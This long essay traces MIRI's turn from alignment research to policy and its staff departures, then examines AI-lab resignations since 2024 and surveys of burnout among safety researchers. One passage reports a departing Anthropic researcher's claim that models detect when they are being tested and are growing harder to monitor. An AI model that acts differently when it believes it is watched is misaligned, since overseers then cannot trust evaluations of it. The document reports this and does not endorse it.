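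A lack of money was not MIRI's immediate problem. In May 2021 one donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, of which it could spend up to $2.5 million a year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

### The conversations of 2021

After losing hope in its own project, MIRI began explaining its views more. In November 2021 it started publishing the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of discussions about AI timelines, alignment and research priorities. The series includes Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano about takeoff, so outsiders could now read the case for a sudden jump in AI capabilities at length.

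MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project the same month. It asked outsiders to write interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, to be used to train language models. MIRI set aside $200,000 for the first examples and $1 million for expanding the work. Few people took part, and MIRI closed the project in May 2024.

In 2022 Yudkowsky published the "Death With Dignity" post and then, in June, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which lists reasons to expect disaster. MIRI paused its newsletter in July. Timelines Wiki interprets the pause as a sign of both internal difficulties and an attempt to rethink strategy. But in December Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, publicly challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to write up their plans for alignment, so the pause is weak evidence that MIRI had gone silent.

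### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

MIRI also kept starting small research projects. Thomas Kwa joined one in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three more people joined later. Kwa worked full time until March 2023, then part time until September. He described the experience in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written conversation on LessWrong.

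The group began with the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities may at some point carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. Soares mentored them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They would take up a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days to a few months. Kwa complained of too few concrete problems, an unclear account of how results would help, and hardly any feedback on the team's progress. He attributed this to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods, and difficulty communicating with him.

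Secrecy added to the trouble. Soares kept most of his detailed models of AI from the group because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more capable. The group also needed his approval to share his ideas. Because members were trying to learn his way of thinking, they could not easily tell which of their ideas came from him, and they had to discuss an idea's origin at length before sharing it with an outsider. Kwa later thought they had been too cautious, since a stuck team probably has few dangerous secrets. When they did talk to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, he raised enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier had he heard them sooner.

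When asked how he felt, Kwa answered "annoyed or angry I guess?", though he did not much resent Soares. He also said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, which made the group less willing to disagree with him. Kwa's complaint was about the project rather than the hopelessness of AI safety. He was excited about good recent work elsewhere in the field and wanted to move there.

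Others on the project disagreed with parts of this account. Jeremy Gillen called his experience "strongly positive" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and thought turning vague problems into concrete ones was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he said he would not have found without Soares. He thought he was more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems.

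Barnett's view lay between Kwa's and Gillen's. He thought the group had lost months on work Soares did not find promising, but he felt he now understood alignment much better. He also wondered whether, if MIRI was right, the technical problem was too hard and they should turn to communications and politics.

Soares replied that he had never offered to run a full mentoring programme. Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much time. They settled on occasional attention, which he called a "sad/grudging shot". His reply explains the odd schedule but does not address Kwa's complaint that secrecy cut the group off from useful criticism.

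All these people worked under the same pessimistic mentor. Kwa and Gillen both accepted that they had not solved any part of alignment, yet Kwa was frustrated and Gillen was glad he had come. Their tolerance for vague problems seems to have affected their morale more than pessimism did.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

In 2023 Soares moved from executive director to president, and Malo Bourgon, who had worked at MIRI since 2012, became chief executive. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) stated that technical research was no longer the top priority.

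MIRI turned to policy and communications partly because it had lost hope in a technical solution and partly because it had become more hopeful about persuading the public. People had responded better than it expected to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview, recorded during his sabbatical, and to his article in *TIME* calling for a halt to large AI training runs. Without some new hope about politics, MIRI might have gone on looking for research plans, as it had for the previous two years.

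In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI planned to continue its alignment research and expand the research team. By that summer it had closed the Agent Foundations team.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about his departure, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly what he was doing, and he planned to do so with help from regular donors on Patreon. His main research question was when an AI that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety, and more generally when one intelligence can trust another.

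Demski reported "a somewhat burned-out feeling about doing highly secretive work". People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they came up with a sufficiently good idea, but he never knew what. He also thought that secret research progressed much more slowly because it lacked feedback, whereas Soares had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed research up. Nobody measured the effect, but Demski had worked under the secrecy policy for years, and Kwa independently complained about the same lack of feedback.

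Demski says he felt "burned-out" about working in secret, and he responded by continuing the same research in public. His post is therefore weak evidence that he had despaired of alignment. But MIRI had lost confidence that such work would produce results in time, and it closed the team although at least one member of the team wanted to continue.

### Counting staff and publications

MIRI's finances show that it did not simply collapse. The table lists figures from its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, alongside examples of each year's public work. Pay includes executive compensation and other salaries and wages.

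| Year | Spending | Pay | Examples of public work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.7m | $0.6m | *Corrigibility* |
| 2016 | $1.8m | $0.9m | *Logical Induction* |
| 2017 | $2.1m | $1.2m | *Functional Decision Theory*; *Inadequate Equilibria* |
| 2018 | $3.7m | $1.9m | *Embedded Agency* |
| 2019 | $6.1m | $3.2m | *Risks from Learned Optimization* |
| 2020 | $7.7m | $4.1m | Cartesian frames; infra-Bayesianism |
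| 2021 | $6.8m | $4.0m | Finite factored sets; *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* |
| 2022 | $5.3m | $3.5m | *AGI Ruin* |
| 2023 | $6.9m | $4.1m | *TIME* article |
| 2024 | $6.5m | $4.3m | Three papers on AI governance |

MIRI's total pay more than tripled between 2017 and 2020, fell by 14% over the next two years and returned to its 2020 level in 2023. The 2023 increase overstates the recovery in staffing, because about two-thirds of it came from Yudkowsky's pay, which rose from about $188,000 in 2022 to $573,000 in 2023.

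Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 32 employees for 2022, based on the tax filing. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 28 for 2024. The form's count covers everyone employed during the year, so the 2024 figure includes people such as Demski who left partway through. The number of employees fell modestly, but the work they did changed greatly.

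MIRI's staff pages are a better record of how its jobs changed than of when people left. In December 2024, months after Demski left, the *Our Team* page still listed him as one of six full-time researchers, though MIRI described the list as incomplete. By May 2026, only two of the six, Fallenstein and Sam Eisenstat, were on MIRI's *Team* page. That page listed 26 people, not counting outside directors. Ten worked in communications, writing or outreach, four were technical governance researchers and four had general research titles.

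Tax filings are also a poor guide to individual departures, because they name only directors, officers and the best-paid employees. Fallenstein is listed for 2019 and 2021 but not 2020. Her 2019 salary of $144,000 would have been too low for the 2020 list, so her absence that year doesn't imply that she left.

Publication counts can be just as misleading. Timelines Wiki labels only one entry for 2020 as a publication, but MIRI's review of that year lists 19 papers, posts and series by its staff and research associates. Those were only highlights, and we would need comparable lists for every year to tell whether output rose or fell.

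The 2020 list is also a poor sample of MIRI's thinking. Eight of the 19 items are by Evan Hubinger, who mostly analysed proposals popular outside MIRI, such as training AI systems by having them debate each other. MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole. Someone reading only its technical posts that year would have greatly overestimated its leaders' interest in other groups' methods.

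By 2024, the research MIRI reported in its filings was no longer an attempt to solve alignment. The organisation described its research programme as technical work "in service of AI governance goals". The three publications it named dealt with the limits of AI evaluations, ways to verify international agreements, and the assumptions that developers should have to state and defend.

### Where the researchers went

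Most of the former MIRI researchers who are easiest to trace stayed in AI safety. Kwa did interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, and then joined METR, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa*. Hubinger went to Anthropic, and Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood Research. Demski continued Agent Foundations research independently. Barnett stayed at MIRI and moved in 2024 to its new technical governance team, where he and Lisa Thiergart were the first staff members.

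All of these people were visible enough to trace, and someone who left for an ordinary software job would be harder to find. The staff who left around December 2020 matter most because they left just after the leaders lost hope in the project. MIRI's explanation, that the new direction no longer suited their skills, doesn't involve morale. The staff's own reasons, destinations and views on takeoff are unknown.

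Many of them may have been engineers, since MIRI had recruited engineers for that project and no longer required such close agreement on research taste. If so, they may have held MIRI's distinctive views less firmly than the people who stayed. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who left MIRI believed in fast takeoff.

### Secrecy, despair and the public case for fast takeoff

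MIRI adopted its secrecy policy two years before Soares's verdict of failure, while it was hiring and its leaders were excited about their work. Its silence between 2018 and 2020 is therefore poor evidence of despair. After 2020, when MIRI's leaders were more openly pessimistic, they published long arguments, and from 2023 they hired people to make their case to the public. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares continued that effort.

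Secrecy probably did more harm to the public case for fast takeoff. In 2018, Soares wrote that explaining MIRI's perspective was no longer a priority, and Christiano published his argument for gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky's long published exchange with Christiano came more than three years later. In between, newcomers could read a full statement of the gradual view, while one of the people best placed to answer it was mostly doing private research.

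Even Kwa, who worked with Soares for a year, had not heard all of his reasons for expecting a sharp left turn. Kwa thought fast takeoff would aggravate that scenario but was not strictly required for it. Barnett thought that nobody could really learn MIRI's picture of alignment from its public writing alone. If people inside the organisation had this much trouble, outsiders could reasonably have found the case for a sudden jump weaker than its proponents did. Opinion in the field could then have drifted towards gradual takeoff even if everyone who expected a fast one had stayed.

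## Resignations and sick leave reported since 2024

Former MIRI staff mostly explained themselves on forums. Since 2024 the press has covered a different group, most of them employees of large AI companies, and at least one resignation has reached a very large audience. These cases came too late to explain what researchers believed between 2015 and 2022, but they are useful because many of these people gave their reasons at the time, and those reasons vary widely.

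### Strain at the UK AI Security Institute

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported on the mental health of staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models. Lee Won-ji (2026) summarised the story for the Korean newspaper ETNews in *Are We Making a Monster?* Several employees had taken leave because of psychological difficulties or had gone to professional counselling. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that the causes were the intense testing before each new model's release and alarm at how quickly AI was improving and spreading. The Financial Times described similar strain at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

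The test deadlines cause workplace stress in the WHO's sense, which more staff or a longer schedule would ease. Time off does less to relieve alarm at AI progress. The four sources mentioned both causes, but it is unclear from their account how much each contributed or whether the same employees suffered from both.

The only count given is "several", which could mean three people or twenty. It doesn't show what share of the institute's staff were affected or how many came back. There is also no comparison with other demanding jobs, which matters because a reader of *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* found broadly similar rates of strain in academia. The testers' views on takeoff are unknown. People on sick leave have scaled back rather than left, so these absences alone did not remove anyone from the field.

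### Coxon's objection to the race

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had decided to leave the industry.

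Coxon objected to the AI race more than to anything he had seen Anthropic do. In an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he expected that it might, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He finally quit because of that pressure combined with models becoming harder to monitor. For example, he said that models can detect when someone is testing them, and that this was now a daily part of the work.

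None of this describes exhaustion or quite despair, because Coxon thought that government intervention or a coordinated slowdown could still help. Within days he made his case on BBC television. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he said there that, without a slowdown soon, there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term.

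Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, since employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He still had equity in OpenAI. Mills contrasts him with other researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares secured. Giving up the shares makes Coxon's stated reason for resigning more believable. The date of a resignation may not show when an employee lost faith in the company, since someone who lost faith in March may have good reason to wait until September to resign.

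Anthropic's staff barely disputed what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, the former MIRI researcher who now leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next decade, though he thought current models posed a low risk and said Anthropic was "trying its best". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

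Coxon and Hubinger are both pessimists, but only one resigned. Coxon may well be more pessimistic, since "a strong chance" in the near term sounds like more than 10% in a decade. They also disagree about strategy. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. An employee who accepts that argument can think extinction quite likely and still stay, while one who rejects it has a reason to leave even at a fairly low p(doom).

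Coxon had never worked in AI safety research, so his resignation did not take a researcher out of the field. If anything, it brought him into the public debate about AI risk.

### Objections from OpenAI's safety staff

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Like Coxon, Robinson objected to his employer, but his complaint is narrower, since a researcher who finds one company's culture broken could reasonably look for a better one and continue the same work.

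Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and later that month he joined Anthropic to work on alignment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, resigned a month before Leike. He left because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly", according to the New York Post (2024). He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%, and the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%. He had lost hope in OpenAI's conduct rather than in alignment research or the future, but his use of the word "hope" makes his resignation easier than Leike's to misread as despair.

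Kokotajlo went on to publish forecasts of AI development and argue publicly for caution. Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with him on the day of Coxon's announcement. He expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within a few years, which makes him one of the few people in these cases whose views bear on takeoff. OpenAI lost an employee with that view when he left, but the public heard much more of it.

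### Unease, fear and ill health

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. His farewell letter was much harder to classify than Coxon's. He wrote that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises, and The Independent complained that he gave few specifics. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it is for himself, Anthropic and society at large to act on their values. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he was leaving partly to write poetry.

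Sharma criticized Anthropic in his letter, but he applied the criticism so widely that it hardly counts as a protest against the company. He did not describe exhaustion in the letter or give a probability of catastrophe. He later explained that he had wanted a period of quiet, which would fit tiredness and a decision to do something else with his life equally well. Calling his departure burnout would attribute to him a reason he did not give.

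Steven Adler's reason for leaving OpenAI was closer to fear. In January 2025 he announced on X that he had left the previous November, after four years of safety work. He was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", and he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to need retirement savings. He kept writing about AI safety afterwards, though fear on this scale might well wear someone down.

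Long hours and ill health can push people out of AI companies whatever they think about the risk of extinction. The clearest account of exhaustion comes from Lilian Weng, who led a safety team at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. In July 2026 she said she was leaving the start-up because of prolonged stress and health problems, and did not mention AI risk. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life and could no longer keep up the pace a start-up requires, according to ITHome's *Behind the AI Race, Workers' Health Becomes a New Cost* (2026). The same article mentions executives at OpenAI and xAI who stepped back because of illness.

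### Protest and burnout

| Who | Withdrawal | Main stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, April 2024 | Objection to the company's conduct | Forecasting and public advocacy |
| Leike | Left OpenAI, May 2024 | Objection to its priorities | Alignment work at Anthropic |
| Adler | Left OpenAI, November 2024 | Fear at the pace of AI | Writing about AI safety |
| Sharma | Left Anthropic, February 2026 | Values and a range of world crises | Planned poetry and a quiet period |
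| Weng | Left Thinking Machines Lab, July 2026 | Stress and ill health | Not stated |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic, September 2026 | Objection to the race | Public calls for a slowdown |
| Robinson | Left OpenAI by early October 2026 | Objection to its culture | Not stated |
| Several UK testers | On leave or in counselling, 2026 | Not given by the staff themselves; sources cite workload and alarm | Not stated |

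Protest resignations and burnout call for different remedies. People who resign in protest think their employer is doing wrong and usually want others to know it, while people who are burned out have been worn down by the work and may just want to be left alone. A month's rest would not have answered Coxon's objection to the race, and a better safety policy would not obviously have restored Weng's health.

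A person can resign both because they are exhausted and because they object to their employer's conduct. Years of losing arguments inside a company could exhaust an employee, who may then find it easier to resign over a principle than to talk about their health. A public statement shows only the reason the person chose to give. Still, none of the four people in the table who objected to an employer also said they were exhausted, and it would be wrong to count them as burnout cases just because they were alarmed.

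Press reports probably make protest look more common than it is, relative to burnout, because protesters seek attention. Coxon's announcement had 169 million views within five days, which paddo puts at 28 times as many as Leike's. Lambert (2026) says in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert, who writes about AI and thinks human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, considers Coxon sincere and attributes the reaction largely to timing. Other researchers had quit over safety before, but by September 2026 a run of AI breakthroughs and security incidents had made the public ready to listen. The strain at the UK institute, by contrast, became public only because four people spoke to a newspaper anonymously.

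### Leaving a company without leaving the field

A protest resignation can reduce pessimism in a laboratory and increase it elsewhere. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the number of worried researchers in the field did not change. Kokotajlo and Adler moved from inside a company to the public debate, where outsiders could hear them more easily. None of these resignations is clearly an exit from AI safety, though Sharma's comes closest.

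The difference between a company and the field would matter even more if people followed the advice of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October 2026. If most safety-minded employees left, surveys of staff at the leading companies would show a sharp fall in concern about AI, although nobody had become less concerned. Many of those who left would move to universities and nonprofits.

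*OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers by 12 October. The researchers said their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts. Because they did not choose to leave, their departures are not evidence of protest or burnout. If they are right, though, the dismissals will change apparent opinion inside OpenAI by more than the loss of three people would, because some of the remaining staff will keep their worries to themselves.

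Many worried people had not left. In February 2026, the week Sharma resigned, Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, wrote that he could "finally feel the existential threat" from AI. In July, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he is not sure they are a majority. He also thinks life inside these companies distorts employees' judgement, and describes their mood as a kind of religious energy. If he is right, working at a laboratory may make some people more pessimistic, and new pessimists could replace those who leave.

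Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. These employees shared much of Coxon's fear but still worked at the companies eleven weeks after he resigned.

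## Surveys of strain and of thoughts of leaving

Surveys can at least show what share of respondents report strain or thoughts of leaving, whereas resignation letters and press reports, such as the Financial Times story about the UK AI Security Institute, give no rates. The most relevant survey dates from 2026.

### Greenberg's survey

Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools for self-improvement, surveyed people with his team who were working on problems that effective altruists consider important and neglected. He discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers in such work. According to the episode summary by Rodriguez (2026), *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, the sample was about 80 people. The number of answers ranged from about 60 to 110 because some questions were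 optional and some people dropped out partway.

Respondents worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. They were mostly between 25 and 45 and had typically worked in their field for less than ten years. The results combine all the causes, so they don't separate distress about AI forecasts from distress about factory farming.

The team listed various psychological challenges and asked people which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

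| Challenge | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing one is not good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, for oneself or others | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but according to Greenberg, most found the work psychologically hard.

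With 80 answers, a figure like 45% or 59% has a margin of sampling error of about 11 percentage points either way. A second sample could easily rank the five most common challenges differently, but the gap between burnout and hopelessness is too wide to be due to chance.

That margin assumes a random sample, but these people chose to take part. People who feel strained are probably the most likely to answer a questionnaire about strain at work, which would push the figures up. The survey probably also missed people who had already quit because of strain, which would push the figures down. If hopeless researchers tend to leave, a survey of those still working will underestimate hopelessness.

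### Hopelessness and thoughts of leaving

About twice as many respondents reported burnout as reported hopelessness or depression. This counts somewhat against the idea that despair about AI is the main strain on safety researchers, since the most common complaints would be familiar in most demanding jobs. But the table shows only how common each challenge is, not how severe, and a less common problem can still cause many departures if it is much harder to live with.

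The question about hopelessness is also a poor measure of pessimism. Greenberg's team combined hopelessness with depression because the two often occur together, so the 29% includes people who are depressed for reasons unrelated to AI. It probably leaves out some calm pessimists, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 70% but isn't distressed by it may not regard that opinion as a psychological challenge.

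Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the questionnaire had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health. Sotala, by contrast, felt better as soon as he decided to stop. Giving up AI safety could relieve one pessimist and make another feel worse, and a questionnaire that covers only harm will not record all of these effects.

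The 45% figure covers anyone who had considered either cutting back or leaving, so it could include someone who once thought about working four days a week but never considered leaving AI safety. Greenberg's team did not report how many respondents went on to cut back or leave. It also did not say whether respondents who reported hopelessness were more likely to consider leaving than those who reported burnout, although it could presumably work that out from its data.

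### The dispute over academia

A commenter on the EA Forum compared Greenberg's figures with figures an AI model had compiled for early-career academics, and found them broadly similar. The commenter suspected that much of the strain in AI safety came from long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers. People in the field may prefer to blame the importance of their work because that explanation is flattering. If ordinary working conditions are largely responsible, AI safety organisations could borrow remedies that universities have tried.

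Another commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same similarity. Academia is notorious for low pay, insecure jobs and producing more PhDs than it can employ, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed without those pressures, the commenter argued, something else must be distressing them, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

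This second argument fails if AI safety jobs are insecure as well, and a long reply argued that many are. It cited a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 places on AI safety research fellowships in 2026, whereas a 2025 estimate found that self-described AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. Many of the fellowships last only a few months, after which fellows must apply for something else. The reply also described 18 people from one cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Five months after their funding extension ended, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed. Postdocs are insecure too, but their contracts usually last for years.

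Similar rates of distress in AI safety and another field can't settle whether pessimism about AI places a special burden on safety researchers. Two fields can reach the same rate for different reasons, and people in one field can be strained by both job insecurity and worry about AI. A better test would compare AI safety researchers who have equally secure jobs but different estimates of the risk. If those who thought catastrophe more likely were no more strained than the others, the case for a special burden would be weak.

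The evidence that AI safety work puts a particular strain on people comes mostly from clinical experience. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, says he thinks their problems go well beyond gloom about the future. He altered his examples to keep the people anonymous. In one, a man lives far from the main AI safety centres and finds that his family doesn't understand his worries. In another, an undergraduate thinks about AI safety constantly, neglects everything else and burns out, and is then depressed because he cannot work on it.

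The undergraduate's belief about AI clearly contributes to his overwork, which supports the second commenter's view. But doctoral students also overwork and feel isolated, and a therapist mostly meets people who have sought help. Ivanov's cases show how fear of catastrophe can wear someone down, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

### Checking the academic figures

The most important figure on the forum list is correct. Nature surveyed more than 7,600 postdocs in June and July 2020, and 51% had considered leaving active research because of mental health concerns related to their work. Greenberg's 45% also includes people who had only considered cutting back, so thoughts of leaving altogether may be a good deal rarer in his sample than among the postdocs. Nature's respondents also chose to take part, and answered early in a pandemic that six in ten thought had damaged their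 career prospects.

According to the list, the same survey found symptoms of anxiety disorders in 39.3% of postdocs and of depressive disorders in 26.5%. These numbers seem to come from a much smaller study, *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy*, in which 39% of 117 postdocs in the Boston area reported symptoms of anxiety disorders and 27% reported symptoms of depressive disorders. The survey cited in the list had 65 times as many respondents.

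The figures for doctoral students are better supported. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 24% had clinically significant depression symptoms and 17% had clinically significant anxiety symptoms. The forum list gives a sample of 15,626 students in nine studies, but that applies only to the anxiety estimate. The depression estimate comes from 16 studies of 23,469 students.

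The individual studies behind those averages varied widely, finding depression in 10% to 47% of students and anxiety in 4% to 49%. Satinsky and colleagues warn that screening questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. Even so, they conclude that doctoral students have higher rates than other young adults.

A newer and larger review found higher rates. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) combined 148 studies of nearly 140,000 people. According to Optics & Photonics News' *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia*, 29.8% had elevated symptoms of depression and 29.7% had elevated symptoms of anxiety.

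These studies mostly measured something different from Greenberg's list. Ticking "anxiety or worry" takes much milder symptoms than reaching the threshold on a clinical questionnaire, so his 54% is not comparable with the 17% for doctoral students. A fairer comparison is with the respondents who appeared to have a clinical disorder, and Greenberg says there were very few of them. By that standard, his respondents may be in better mental health than academics, though he gives no percentage, so the size of the difference is unknown. Still, if fear of catastrophe were adding a great deal of clinical illness to the usual stresses of research, one would expect more such cases.

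Loneliness is easier to compare, though the pandemic complicates the comparison. Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022), in *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, found severe loneliness in almost 25% of 222 doctoral researchers during Germany's lockdown. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *All is not well with Canada’s postdoctoral scholars* reports on a 2020 survey in which postdocs responded to a list of challenges, much as Greenberg's respondents did. It gives figures of 79% for mental health challenges and 38% for loneliness. If the 38% is a share of those with mental health challenges, then 30% of all respondents reported loneliness. Greenberg's 32% is in the same range, but his respondents were not living through a lockdown.

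Burnout rates are the hardest to compare. A review cited in *Factors associated with the mental health of early‐career dementia researchers* found that 27% of academic staff regularly experienced burnout. Of Greenberg's respondents, 59% had "some experience" of it, which could mean one bad month several years ago. He added that people use the word for different things, from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function.

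The academic studies make the first commenter's explanation plausible, because they repeatedly find strain alongside insecure work. Dreisörner and colleagues list short contracts, competition, isolation and feeling like an impostor among the pressures that early-career researchers report. In the Netherlands, a survey by the Young Academy found moderate to severe symptoms of depression in about a quarter of academics, and Voxweb's *A quarter of academics experience symptoms of depression or anxiety* says that the Academy linked such problems partly to temporary contracts and pressure to publish. Researchers can therefore become distressed without expecting human extinction. AI safety researchers might still have an extra burden, but the totals alone are not evidence of one.

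### Temperament among alignment researchers

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who do no technical alignment work. It recruited the alignment researchers through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. It asked them about their personality and values as well as their opinions on alignment, but *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports no measure of burnout, current mood or plans to leave.

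The researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety. People who worry easily may be more likely to take up a subject like AI risk, and they would probably have worried in another profession too. Neither commenter in the forum dispute had considered this explanation. Greenberg describes himself as a lifelong worrier who once had trouble enjoying weekends.

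AE Studio found that both alignment researchers and effective altruists were more neurotic than other people, but *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* found that effective altruists in general tended to be less neurotic. The two surveys used different samples and questionnaires, which may explain the conflict.

AE Studio also found that leaders of alignment organisations were unusually optimistic by temperament. It measured optimism with statements about seeing the glass as half full, so the result concerns general outlook, not p(doom). Optimists may be more willing to start organisations, or pessimists may be more likely to give up running them. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

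One reader who quit the long questionnaire partway through guessed that the respondents were mostly junior people who placed a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

That is a reasonable defence of the sample as a picture of the field in 2024, but the survey's findings on temperament are weak evidence about the pessimists of 2015 to 2022. Only about 40% of the researchers had been involved for two years or more, so most had arrived since early 2022. MIRI is also not on the list of employers that respondents named.

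### Climate scientists

Climate scientists also study a future they fear, and many have done so for decades. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed scientists who had helped write a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It contacted 233 of them, and 92 replied. Six in ten respondents expected the world to warm by at least 3°C by the end of the century. About the same share said that concern over climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress.

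The Guardian ran a larger survey in 2024. It contacted 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports published since 2018, and 380 replied. More than three-quarters expected at least 2.5°C of warming, far above the internationally agreed target of 1.5°C. Many wrote of feeling hopeless, angry or afraid.

Serious distress evidently doesn't stop people from doing this work, since all the scientists had recently helped write or edit IPCC reports, a long and unpaid job. But both surveys started from lists of people who had persisted. A young climate scientist who despaired and went into banking would not have been on either list. The surveys therefore cannot show whether distress drives people out, a limitation they share with Greenberg's.

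IPCC authors are also mostly established academics with more secure jobs than someone on a three-month AI safety fellowship, and few of them expect climate change to kill everyone. Their experience suggests that a frightening forecast can cause widespread distress even where careers are stable, which gives some support to the second commenter on the EA Forum. It is a weaker guide to how people behave when they think humanity has only a few years left.

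### How strongly burnout predicts quitting

Greenberg's survey doesn't show how many strained people actually leave, but research on other occupations can help. In *Born to Burnout*, Swider and Zimmerman (2010) combined earlier studies of burnout and its consequences. They found that exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of accomplishment together had a correlation of 0.33 with actually leaving a job, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

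Suppose half of an organisation's staff are burned out and a fifth of all staff leave in a given period. If the correlation between burnout and leaving were 0.33, about 33% of the burned-out staff would leave, compared with 7% of the others. Burned-out staff would be much more likely to leave, but two-thirds of them would stay, so the number of burned-out staff is a poor estimate of the number of future departures.

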